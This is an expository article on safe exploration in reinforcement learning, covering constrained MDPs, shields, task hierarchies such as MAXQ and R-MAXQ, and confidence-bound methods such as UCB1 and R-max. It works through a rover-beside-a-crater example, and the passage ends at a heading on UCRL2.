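# Limiting exploration in reinforcement learning to avoid sub-optimal or unsafe actions

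## Why trial and error needs limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and observing the rewards that follow. The agent isn't shown the right answers, so it has to try actions whose results are uncertain, which is called exploration. Some of these trials waste time and some do damage. The damage rarely matters in a simulator, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect more agents to train in the real world because some tasks are too hard to simulate well. A robot that experiments there can hurt somebody. A number of methods therefore restrict what an agent may try while it learns, some to save time and others to prevent harm. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both take actions away from the agent.

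The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

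$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Given $T$ and $R$, a computer could work out an optimal policy without trying any actions. A reinforcement-learning agent has to estimate what it needs from experience, and if it always takes the action that looks best so far, a few unlucky samples can make it avoid a good action permanently. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy action choice, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value.

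Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of every action in every state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) explains that the usual convergence proofs for these estimates require every state-action pair to keep a non-zero chance of being visited. Exploration must therefore continue indefinitely, and it must include dangerous actions such as driving off a ledge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

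### A rover beside a crater

A rover moves on a grid one cell at a time, north, south, east or west, and every move works as intended. A site with rock samples lies ten steps east of its base, and a crater runs along the south side of the whole route. Reaching the site earns 20 points and each step subtracts one, with no discounting. The straight route along the crater's edge therefore earns 10 points, the most any route can earn.

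Suppose the rover already knows this route but still explores, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On each step it has a 10% chance of moving at random, and one random move in four goes south, so each step carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. The chance of ten steps without a fall is $0.975^{10}$, or about 78%. A trip thus has about a 22% chance of ending in the crater, and 100 trips bring about 22 falls, provided a crew hauls the rover out each time. (The sum covers ten steps beside the crater and ignores the extra steps that random moves north or west would cost.)

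Those moves north and west are merely sub-optimal actions, which means they lead to less long-run reward than the best action available. The crater is an unsafe state, one that the designers want the rover never to enter, whatever reward it offers. On the current map, the step south is both sub-optimal and unsafe. If there were a 500-point sample at the bottom of the crater, that step would become the best move on the map, but the crater would be just as unsafe.

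Without the recovery crew, the crater is also a trap, meaning a state or region from which the agent cannot return to good states. On average, the rover first falls in on its fourth or fifth trip, after which it can no longer use what it has learned. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash on its own. Many unsafe states are less severe. In the simulated tasks of Ray and colleagues, a robot can drive into a marked hazard and out again, and receives a penalty for doing so. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

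Harmful exploration can also be wasteful. In *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) studied Pommerman, a game in which players attack each other with bombs that explode ten steps after being placed. An agent that explores at random keeps blowing itself up, and often learns never to place a bomb, although bombs are its only weapon. These accidents also slow learning because the agent rarely survives long enough to see a bomb do any good, so a limit that prevented them would speed up learning too.

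### What to count

In other tasks harm and waste come apart, and then a great deal depends on the choice of measure. Four measures matter most for comparing methods:

- Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy.
- The number of clearly sub-optimal steps counts the steps on which the agent's action falls short of the best one, in long-run value, by more than a fixed margin.
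- The number of violations counts breaches of a safety constraint, during learning as well as after it.
- The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is the chance that at least one such breach happens.

The first two concern sample efficiency, or how few real interactions an agent needs to learn a good policy, and the other two concern harm. Efficiency and avoiding harm can conflict, as a comparison of the exploring rover with a second one shows. The second rover makes no random moves and climbs three rows away from the edge before turning east. Its detour takes 16 steps and earns 4 points.

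| Over 100 trips | Edge rover, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Detour rover |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | about 340 points | 600 points |
| Clearly sub-optimal steps (loss of more than 1 point) | about 67 | 300 |
| Violations (falls) | about 22 | 0 |
| Probability of ever entering the crater | almost exactly 1 | 0 |

The edge rover loses the sample on about 22 of its 100 trips and still averages 6.6 points a trip, well above the detour's 4. Counting the time lost to its other wrong turns would narrow the gap in regret but not close it. Judging the two rovers by regret would therefore favor the edge rover, even though its chance of completing all 100 trips without falling into the crater is about one in a hundred billion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, raises the same objection to speed as a goal, saying that a robot that learns quickly by crashing over and over is not acceptable.

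The designers could change the reward so that the rover loses 100 points for each fall, which would raise its regret above 2,500 and reverse the ranking. But they would have to choose the right penalty in advance, which is difficult. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a Q-learning agent trained to collect checkpoints near a gravity well, with a penalty for crashing into it. The agent's final policy earned 30.35 points per episode and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. A second agent trained behind a shield, a program that blocks actions it computes to be too risky. With a shield built from the true transition probabilities, that agent earned 19.86 points per episode and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. In another task, the agent chooses between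 a safe road and one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. The unshielded agent took the higher-reward road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. If the risk is even along the road, it is only about half a percent per step, and the rover's small risks add up in the same way.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

The constrained MDP takes safety out of the reward. It adds to the ordinary MDP one or more cost signals, separate from the reward, and a limit for each:

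$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward of a policy, $J_{c_i}$ is its expected total for the $i$-th cost, and $d_i$ is the limit the designer chooses for that cost. *Safety Gym* (OpenAI, 2019), which announced the tasks built by Ray and colleagues, explains the advantage of constraints with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine without knowing what collision rate will result. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

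The limit applies to an average, though. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh et al. (2025) object that this leaves room for rare catastrophes. For example, a rover that is allowed to fall into a crater once in 100 trips on average can still satisfy its constraint after it has fallen. They instead define a set of failure states and require the probability of ever entering it to be zero. An agent can meet this much stricter requirement only if some policy keeps it out of that set whatever the environment does.

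A second gap matters more for exploration. During learning, the agent runs through a long series of policies, most of them bad. A constraint on the final policy doesn't restrict what the agent tries along the way, as a limit on exploration would, so the agent may have many accidents before it reaches a perfectly safe policy. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, note that many benchmark comparisons score only the reward and cost of the trained policy.

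An agent that appears nearly safe at the end of training may have taken many unsafe steps along the way. Ray and colleagues therefore also recorded the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training. On 18 tasks, they compared several algorithms with PPO, a widely used algorithm that here received no information about safety. A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty ended with 2.6% of plain PPO's constraint violation, but its cost rate over training was 24.5% of plain PPO's. These figures differ partly because violation counts only the cost above the limit, while the cost rate counts all of it. Even so, the penalized version took about a quarter as many unsafe steps per interaction during training as plain PPO, which the final violation figure alone would not show. It also collected only 24% of plain PPO's reward.

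Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car with a standard algorithm and ended the episode whenever the car hit a wall or an obstacle. The running total of violations climbed early in training, then levelled off as the car learned to avoid them. The car drove fairly safely by the end, but only after those violations had happened. When they added a filter that simulated each proposed action and overrode any that would leave the car unable to stop safely, there were no violations in any of the five runs on either task. The filtered car also learned much faster on the task that gave high rewards for speed near a wall. The gain was smaller on the other task, where the direct route was often safe anyway. A limit meant to prevent harm may therefore also speed up learning, depending on how much of the agent's wasted effort goes into dangerous actions.

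Proofs can have the same gap as experiments. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that neither the policy it returns nor any policy it runs after an initial estimation phase violates the constraints. During that phase, each policy may violate them by up to a fixed amount. The "zero violation" guarantee therefore covers most of the learning but not the start, when the agent knows least.

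Even a count of violations during learning can mislead. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) analyses algorithms that may break constraints as they learn, as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode then shrinks towards zero, but the total can still be large. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes two ways of calculating that total, both based on each episode's expected cost minus the limit. One adds up all these differences, so safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, while the other leaves out the negative differences. With a limit of 0.1 expected falls per trip, if the rover explores along the edge for 40 trips and then takes the detour for 60, it falls about nine times. The first sum is about −1, which looks like compliance, while the second is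 about 5.

Neither sum measures how bad an episode was. Eckel and colleagues show two paths with similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three, and argue that the longer stretch does more harm and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. Whether it does more harm surely depends on the hazard, because exceeding a speed limit for three seconds is better than exceeding it for eight, while even one step into the crater is too many.

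### Changing the goal or changing the trials

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the objective, so that the agent looks for a different policy, and those that keep the objective but change how the agent explores. They acknowledge that the groups overlap, because a new objective also changes what the agent tries. They place constrained MDPs in the first group but grant that these might belong in the second.

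Changing the objective can change which policy is best. García and Fernández repeat an example with two policies whose expected returns are almost equal, 311 and 310, each plus the same small discounted term. In the worst case, the first policy earns 44 and the second still earns 310. Maximising the expected return therefore selects the first policy, while maximising the worst case selects the second. But maximising the worst case gives full weight to disasters that may never happen, and in one test on a simulated cliff this pessimism did more harm than good. A less strict option subtracts a weighted risk from the expected return, where risk can be defined as the probability of ending in an error state.

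But the agent has to learn that probability, and García and Fernández point out that the usual way of estimating it requires the agent to repeatedly visit error states, such as helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. This seems to be the main weakness of relying on the objective alone, because the agent learns to avoid the crater only after falling into it enough times.

Changing how the agent explores can take effect earlier. In the survey's classification, these changes use either a risk measure to guide the choice of action or outside knowledge, such as a teacher's demonstrations or advice. Starting with good knowledge is not enough by itself, according to the survey, because the agent may still enter dangerous situations when it later explores to improve on that knowledge. The same group can include methods that mainly save time, such as those that use confidence bounds (the range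 of values consistent with the data) to stop trying actions that are almost certainly poor.

Such limits can also keep the agent from finding better behavior. Chen observes that a fixed ban on an action in a state violates the condition that every state-action pair keeps a chance of being visited, so the agent may learn a sub-optimal policy. On a 4×4 grid, a rule against moving right twice in a row still lets the agent try every action in the states Chen considers, because it can reach the same cell by different routes. But if the agent may move right only after moving up twice, it never tries moving right in the lower two rows, and it will miss the best route if that route requires such a move. Brorholt and colleagues note that limits can work against safety, because reducing violations during training requires more cautious exploration, which can keep the agent from discovering a route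 that is both faster and safer.

An agent that starts with no outside knowledge and learns only from random trials has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) defines safe exploration as meeting the constraints while the agent gathers its data, but states that purely online training cannot achieve zero failures when the only safety signal is the failure itself. For example, a rover needs some knowledge of craters before it sets out if it is to avoid even its first fall.

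## Task hierarchies that rule out actions, from 1998

Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives an agent prior knowledge about its task. A designer splits the task into subtasks and lists the actions that each one permits, and the agent can choose only from those actions as it learns. For example, a taxi has to fetch a passenger and then deliver them, so the designer can leave the drop-off action out of the first subtask. The researchers who developed the first such methods mainly wanted faster learning, but the lists also determine which mistakes the agent can make.

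### Programs with gaps

*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997; in print 1998) lets the designer write most of the agent's program and leave the rest to be learned. The program is a hierarchy of abstract machines, which are small controllers that call one another like subroutines. At some points, called choice points, the designer lists several possible next moves, and the agent learns which to choose. The program determines everything else the agent does.

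Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes the maze on which Parr tested the idea. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right through hallways and intersections with obstacles in them. At an intersection, the top machine chooses a compass direction, but only from those that lead into a hallway. Lower machines then take the agent out of the intersection and along the hallway. On the way, the agent chooses among four maneuvers. Two follow a wall or obstacle to one side or the other, and two take a step back and then five steps sideways. An ordinary Q-learning agent chooses a single move in every cell. Parr's method stores 4,300 values for this maze, while ordinary Q-learning needs up to 16,704.

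### Options and where they may start

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proposed a simpler building block, the option, which is a multi-step behavior with three parts, written $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option, the policy $\pi$ chooses the actions while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For example, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger might be available only where the charger is in sight.

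A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose between long and short behaviors in the same way. Q-learning needs only a small change. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps, collects discounted reward $r$ and ends in $s'$, the agent updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far each new result moves the estimate.

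The initiation set keeps the robot from trying to dock where docking cannot succeed, but it restricts only the option. As long as all single actions remain available, the agent can still do everything it could do before, including anything harmful. To rule out behavior, the designer must also remove single actions, which may exclude the best policy.

Sutton and colleagues tested both arrangements in a grid of four rooms, with eight options that each lead from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. Agents with these options reached the goal much sooner than agents with single moves alone, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents with only the exit options did worse than the others in the long run. None of their options stopped at the goal, so they reached it only by accident, when one of the grid's unreliable moves pushed them onto it.

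### MAXQ and the Taxi task

In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, the designer defines each subtask by its goal, and the agent learns how to reach it. Each subtask has an end condition, a list of the actions and other subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward, which is an artificial reward that ranks the states where the subtask can end.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5×5 grid with four marked locations: red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one of these locations and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or put the passenger down. It loses 1 point for every action, earns 20 for a successful delivery, and loses 10 for an illegal pick-up or put-down. Dietterich divides the task into four subtasks.

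| Subtask | Goal | May call | Never tries itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Complete the whole trip | Get, Put | Any single action |
| Get | Passenger is in the taxi | Navigate, pick-up | Put-down |
| Put | Passenger is at the destination | Navigate, put-down | Pick-up |
| Navigate(t) | Taxi is at location t | North, south, east, west | Pick-up, put-down |

A subtask can't start in a state where its ending condition already holds. Get ends once the passenger is aboard, and Dietterich counts Put as ended whenever the taxi is empty, so the taxi never tries to pick up a passenger who is already inside or put down one it hasn't picked up. But Get permits a pick-up on any square, so the taxi can still stop at an empty corner, try to pick somebody up and lose 10 points.

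The agent learns the value of each choice in two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $i$ is the current subtask and $a$ is the action or subtask it calls. $V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent expects while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it expects from then until $i$ is complete. Suppose the taxi is one square south of the red location, where a passenger is waiting to go to blue, seven moves away. The best plan takes ten actions and earns 20 points for the delivery, so its value is 10. MAXQ builds this number from the bottom up:

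- The move north costs 1 point, so its value is −1.
- That move completes Navigate(red), which adds 0.
- Get still needs the pick-up, which adds −1.
- Root still needs seven moves and the put-down, and then collects the 20 points, which adds 12.

The sum is $-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$.

Splitting the value in this way lets each subtask leave out information irrelevant to it. The route to the red location is the same whether the taxi is empty or full, so the agent learns it once and uses it in both Get and Put. With all such simplifications, MAXQ stores 632 values for the Taxi task, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

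Dietterich measured the effect on a harder version, in which moves sometimes go sideways and the passenger may change destination shortly after setting off. Averaged over 100 runs, every version of MAXQ did better than ordinary Q-learning at the start, which Dietterich attributed to the excluded actions. Without the savings in stored values, MAXQ took longer than Q-learning to converge. With them, it reached the best level its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as Q-learning needed to reach the same level.

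In Parr's maze, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than Q-learning, even though the task has almost no details that a learner can ignore. This comparison is less controlled because Dietterich gave the two learners different exploration rules.

### When the hierarchy leaves out the best policy

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimality for a policy learned within a hierarchy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy only has to be the best for each subtask separately, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. Parr's algorithm converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, while Dietterich proves only that MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal one.

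A robot in a room with two doors shows the difference. Its goal is in the next room, two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. If the subtask of leaving the room treats both doors as equally good, the robot learns to use the nearer one. From a square four moves from the upper door and two from the lower, it takes the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves, when the upper door would take six. The hierarchy allows the shorter route, but the robot doesn't learn it. Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower would fix this, if the designer could guess those values. The weaker standard lets the robot reuse what it learned about leaving the room wherever the goal is.

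Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be far from the best. Suppose the designers of the rover beside the crater give it three subtasks. Climb permits only moves north and ends three rows up, Cross permits only moves east and ends level with the rock samples, and Descend permits only moves south and ends at the samples. Only the 16-step detour, worth 4 points, fits this hierarchy, so it is optimal by both standards. The hierarchy rules out the route along the edge, worth 10 points, so the rover will never learn to take it, however much experience it gets.

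A milder loss of the same kind occurs when the passenger changes destination, because the taxi has to finish driving to the old destination before it can choose again. Ordinary Q-learning, which can choose again at every step, eventually performed better. Dietterich fixed this by letting the taxi abandon a subtask partway. During training, the agent went from completing every subtask to choosing again at each step, and it then reached the best possible performance.

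### R-MAXQ and the cost of illegal actions

Jong and Stone (2008), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined MAXQ with R-max, an algorithm that assumes the best about any action it has tried too few times. Their algorithm, R-MAXQ, counts how often the agent has taken each single action $a$ in each state $s$, written $n(s,a)$, and adds up the rewards that followed, $r(s,a)$. It then estimates the action's reward as

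$$R^a(s) = \begin{cases} r(s,a)/n(s,a) & \text{if } n(s,a) \ge m \\ V^{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is a chosen number of trials and $V^{\max}$ is at least as high as any value the agent could achieve. The algorithm estimates transition probabilities from the same counts. Each subtask uses these estimates to plan, and passes its own expected reward and likely end states up to the subtask that called it. The high assumed values draw the agent towards untried actions, but only towards those that the hierarchy permits.

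Jong and Stone sketch a proof that R-MAXQ will probably act close to recursively optimally on all but a finite number of steps. The number may be very large, because errors in the estimates can grow at each level of the hierarchy. To match the accuracy that R-max gets from $m$ trials of each action in each state, R-MAXQ may need

$$m' = O\left(m\left(\frac{TL}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2h}\right)$$

trials. $T$ is the largest number of states in which any subtask can end, $L$ measures how many steps ahead the agent has to look, and $h$ is the number of levels of subtasks below the root. In the Taxi task $h$ is 2, so the exponent is 4, and even if the fraction were only 10, the bound would multiply $m$ by 10,000. Jong and Stone consider the bound loose. With the same $m$, R-MAXQ spends no more time exploring than R-max does, and in their experiments they set $m$ to 5 for both.

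They had expected the hierarchy to make no difference to R-max unless it also let subtasks ignore details. Over 100 runs of the Taxi task, R-max did settle on an optimal policy in many fewer episodes, but R-MAXQ earned much more reward in total. The illegal actions explain why. R-max tries a put-down in all 396 states where it is wrong, while R-MAXQ can reach only 12 of them, those with the passenger aboard at the wrong marked location. R-MAXQ also never tries a pick-up in the 100 states where the passenger is already in the taxi. At five trials each and 10 points a time, the saving is

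$$10 \times (396 - 12 + 100) \times 5 = 24{,}200 \text{ points}$$

which, according to Jong and Stone, accounts for the difference in total reward. Essentially all of the gain therefore came from illegal actions that the agent never tried.

The hierarchy still permits many other illegal actions. By the same way of counting, a pick-up is wrong in 288 of the states in which the passenger is waiting, and Get permits it in all of them. R-MAXQ only postpones many of these errors, because it can't try a pick-up away from the marked locations until an episode starts there, and this is why it settled later than R-max. In all, the hierarchy removes 484 of 784 illegal state-action pairs, or about 62%. In a preliminary test, Jong and Stone let the root call every individual action as well as the navigation subtasks, and the advantage over R-max disappeared.

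### Why hierarchies help

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the same question for options. They used a four-room grid of 104 cells with the goal near the lower right corner, and averaged each result over 50 runs. One agent started with four perfect options that led to the four doorways from anywhere in the grid. It learned more slowly than an agent with no options.

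The slowdown came from the agent's exploration. The agent chooses at random until it has found the goal once, and every doorway is at least five steps from the goal. Away from the doorways, half of its eight choices are options that carry it back to a doorway. Starting from a doorway, the chance of choosing five single moves in a row is about 1 in 28, and those moves also have to go in the right direction. Making the options unavailable in the goal's room solved the problem, as did withholding them for the first 20 episodes. Sutton and colleagues had seen no such slowdown when they added options to single moves, perhaps because each of their options worked only within a single room and led to one of that room's exits.

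Some of the gains that earlier studies had credited to options came from experience replay, which means learning repeatedly from stored experience. Those studies often used replay to work out an option's policy. When Jong and colleagues gave an agent the same amount of replay without any options, it improved just as much. In another test, they set all starting value estimates high so that the agent would try everything. Options then made no difference, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try all the other actions to find out that they were worse.

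Replacing single moves with options did help. One agent was limited to options outside the goal's room and to single moves inside it. It learned very quickly because it never had to explore the other three rooms cell by cell. The gain in the Taxi result also depended on removing actions.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) returned to the question with neural networks and a simulated four-legged robot. In four tasks, the robot had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. In the best hierarchical agent, an upper policy set a target position every ten steps and a lower policy moved the joints to reach it. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress within 10 million steps.

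To separate the hierarchy's effect on exploration from its effect on learning, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on a mixture of 70% its own experience and 30% experience collected by a hierarchical agent. With rewards summed over three steps at a time, the ordinary agent did as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze. They then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring. One switched at random between an agent that pursued reward and another that headed for random positions, and the other switched among five agents that all pursued reward. Both methods followed one agent for several steps at a time, and each matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. They conclude that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration, though they tested only a few designs and did not test whether agents could carry skills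 over to new tasks.

Hierarchy helped the taxi explore by reducing the number of actions it tried, but it helped the four-legged robot by keeping it going in one direction for longer, so that it covered more ground. On a real site, that could also bring the robot to a hazard sooner, so evidence that hierarchy improves exploration does not show that it makes exploration safer.

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that hierarchical agents tend to trade some performance for the ability to learn from less data. A ready-made skill for opening doors, for example, saves the agent from learning the motion but may fail on a door that sticks. They also write that it is still unclear what makes a structure good. In much current work, agents discover the structure themselves. This can take more interactions than solving the task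 would, so it is useful mainly when the agent can reuse the structure in many tasks.

### Only the harms the designer excluded

The rover with three subtasks never falls into the crater, even on its first trip and even if it picks at random among the moves its subtasks permit. Few learning methods can offer this. The rover is safe because the designers knew where the crater was and left out every move that leads into it. If their map had missed a pit on the row that Cross uses, the rover would drive into it on every trip and could never learn to go around, because Cross permits only moves east. An ordinary agent that survived its first fall would at least have a chance to learn from it.

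The Taxi hierarchy excludes actions that make no sense, which are not always the harmful ones. Of the 396 wrong put-downs, 300 happen with no passenger aboard and would hurt nobody. In the other 96, the taxi tries to let the passenger out in the wrong place. The hierarchy prevents 84 of these but permits the 12 at the wrong marked locations, and R-MAXQ may try each of them five times. If the passenger got out each time, up to 60 people would be left at the wrong address. A designer could prevent all 96 by permitting a put-down only at the destination.

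A task hierarchy rules out a known harm only if the designer excludes the actions that lead to it. In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel, and the hierarchy includes a subtask for refueling. The taxi can still set off to fetch a passenger when its tank is nearly empty, so it has to learn from the penalty when to refuel. The designer could instead let the Get and Put subtasks start only when the taxi has enough fuel for the trip, much as an initiation set limits where an option can start.

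Sometimes the designer knows that hazards exist but not where they are. In Jong's *Structured Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), a simulated robot gathers resources in an area with danger zones, where it can lose up to 40 points per action instead of the usual 1. Giving the robot a separate subtask for fetching each resource would not restrict its routes, so it would still discover the zones by driving into them.

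Letting the agent discover its own hierarchy doesn't remove this problem. Jong and colleagues ask how an agent could learn that it needn't explore three of the four rooms without first exploring them, and an agent would face the same difficulty with a crater. Klissarov and colleagues point to existing datasets and large pretrained models as sources of structure that require less new interaction. A hierarchy from such a source could exclude a hazard before the agent's first trial, but only if the data or the model already contained some information about it.

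## Confidence bounds on untried actions, from 2002

An agent without a designer's list of permitted actions has to decide from its own results which actions to stop trying. A few poor results may be bad luck, so it needs to judge how many are enough to rule an action out. It can do this by keeping a confidence interval for each action, a range that contains the action's true average reward with a known high probability. The range narrows as the agent repeats the action. While the top of the range is high, the action might be the best one, so the agent has a reason to try it again.

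### The UCB1 index

The idea is easiest to follow in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among several slot machines. Each machine pays a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. Playing a machine doesn't change it or the others, so the agent can't get stuck anywhere. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule for this problem called UCB1, short for upper confidence bound. The agent plays every machine once. After $t$ plays in all, if $n$ of them were on a certain machine and paid $\bar{x}$ on average, that machine's index is

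$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

and the agent next plays the machine with the highest index.

The square root comes from a standard inequality, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$, the chance that their average falls short of $\mu$ by $c$ or more is at most

$$P(\bar{x} \le \mu - c) \le e^{-2nc^2}$$

Setting $c = \sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$ turns the right-hand side into $e^{-4 \ln t}$, or $t^{-4}$. After 100 plays, the chance that a machine's index lies below its true mean is therefore at most one in a hundred million. The proof adds up such chances over every play and every possible pair of trial counts for two machines, and the sum stays small only if each chance shrinks this fast.

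Suppose that machine A has paid 0.7 on average over 80 plays and machine B has paid 0.4 over 20, so $t = 100$. Their indices are

$$A: \; 0.7 + \sqrt{\frac{9.21}{80}} = 1.04 \qquad B: \; 0.4 + \sqrt{\frac{9.21}{20}} = 1.08$$

and the agent plays B, although A has paid much better so far. If B goes on paying 0.4 on average, the agent plays it three times in a row before A's index is higher again. B's later turns come at longer and longer intervals, but they never stop, because $\ln t$ keeps growing while $n$ stands still.

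If a machine's true mean is $\Delta$ below the best, Auer and colleagues prove that the expected number of times UCB1 plays it in $N$ plays is at most

$$\frac{8 \ln N}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

If two machines' average rewards differ by 0.3, UCB1 plays the worse one on average at most about 823 times in 10,000 plays and 1,232 times in a million. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ picks the worse machine at random on 5% of its plays, or 500 times in 10,000 and 50,000 times in a million. Lai and Robbins had already shown that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, so UCB1 can be improved only by a constant factor. Researchers later used UCB1's index to guide tree search.

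### Dropping an action for good

UCB1 postpones poor actions without ever excluding them. A stricter rule, action elimination, drops an action permanently once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*, analysed a version in which the agent plays every remaining machine once per round. With $k$ machines, after $t$ rounds, each average has a margin of error of

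$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(c\,k\,t^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a mistake and $c$ is a constant greater than 4. The agent drops any machine whose average is at least $2\alpha_t$ below the highest one. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it never drops the best machine.

Machine B is far from elimination after its first 20 plays. With UCB1's margins, its upper bound is 1.08, well above A's lower bound of 0.36. If the averages stayed at 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 5$, the agent would drop B after about 830 plays of each machine. UCB1's bound allows about as many plays of B in the first 10,000 plays, but the agent that eliminates B stops playing it after that point.

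The same rule works in tasks with many states if the agent keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the long-run value of every action in every state. Even-Dar and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 method for planning with a known model. They wanted to save samples, since trials are often harder to obtain than computing time, and in simulations their agents learned considerably faster than epsilon-greedy Q-learning. The chance of eliminating the best action is at most $\delta$, whereas a designer's fixed ban may remove it without anybody noticing. But the agent must try an action repeatedly before dropping it, so elimination can save time on slot machines but is a very poor way to learn about hazards such as craters.

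### R-max and the unseen crater

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), which R-MAXQ combined with a task hierarchy, applies optimism to whole sequences of actions. A state-action pair counts as unknown until the agent has tried it enough times, and the agent plans as if every unknown pair led to the maximum reward forever. Whenever a pair becomes known, the agent plans again.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that a plan made in this way either earns close to the best possible reward or has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown pair. There are only so many pairs to discover, so the agent can't go on discovering them forever. With high probability it comes close to the best average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the task. The polynomial is enormous, though. The proof requires at least

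$$\left(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3$$

trials before a pair counts as known, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is the number of steps an optimal policy needs to get near its long-run average, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With 100 states, $T = 10$, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, that comes to 64 trillion trials of each action in each state. Jong and Stone used five.

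The rover beside the crater needs to try each move only once, because its moves always work as intended. Suppose it starts without a map and assumes every untried move is worth 20 points, the reward for reaching the rock samples. At the base, all four directions look equally good, so if the rover breaks ties at random, it has a one in four chance of driving south into the crater on its first move.

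The R-max rover can still fall after it finds the 10-point route. It estimates that driving $k$ steps east and then turning south is worth $20 - k$ points, which is at least 11 from each of the ten cells along the edge, so it will try the southward move from every one of them. With a crew to haul it out, it falls ten times and then never again, while the epsilon-greedy rover falls about 22 times in every 100 trips for as long as it explores. Without a crew, the R-max rover cannot continue after its first fall. A penalty of 100 points for falling would not prevent these falls, because the rover values an untried move at 20 points until it has fallen from that cell.

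### UCRL2 and the diameter

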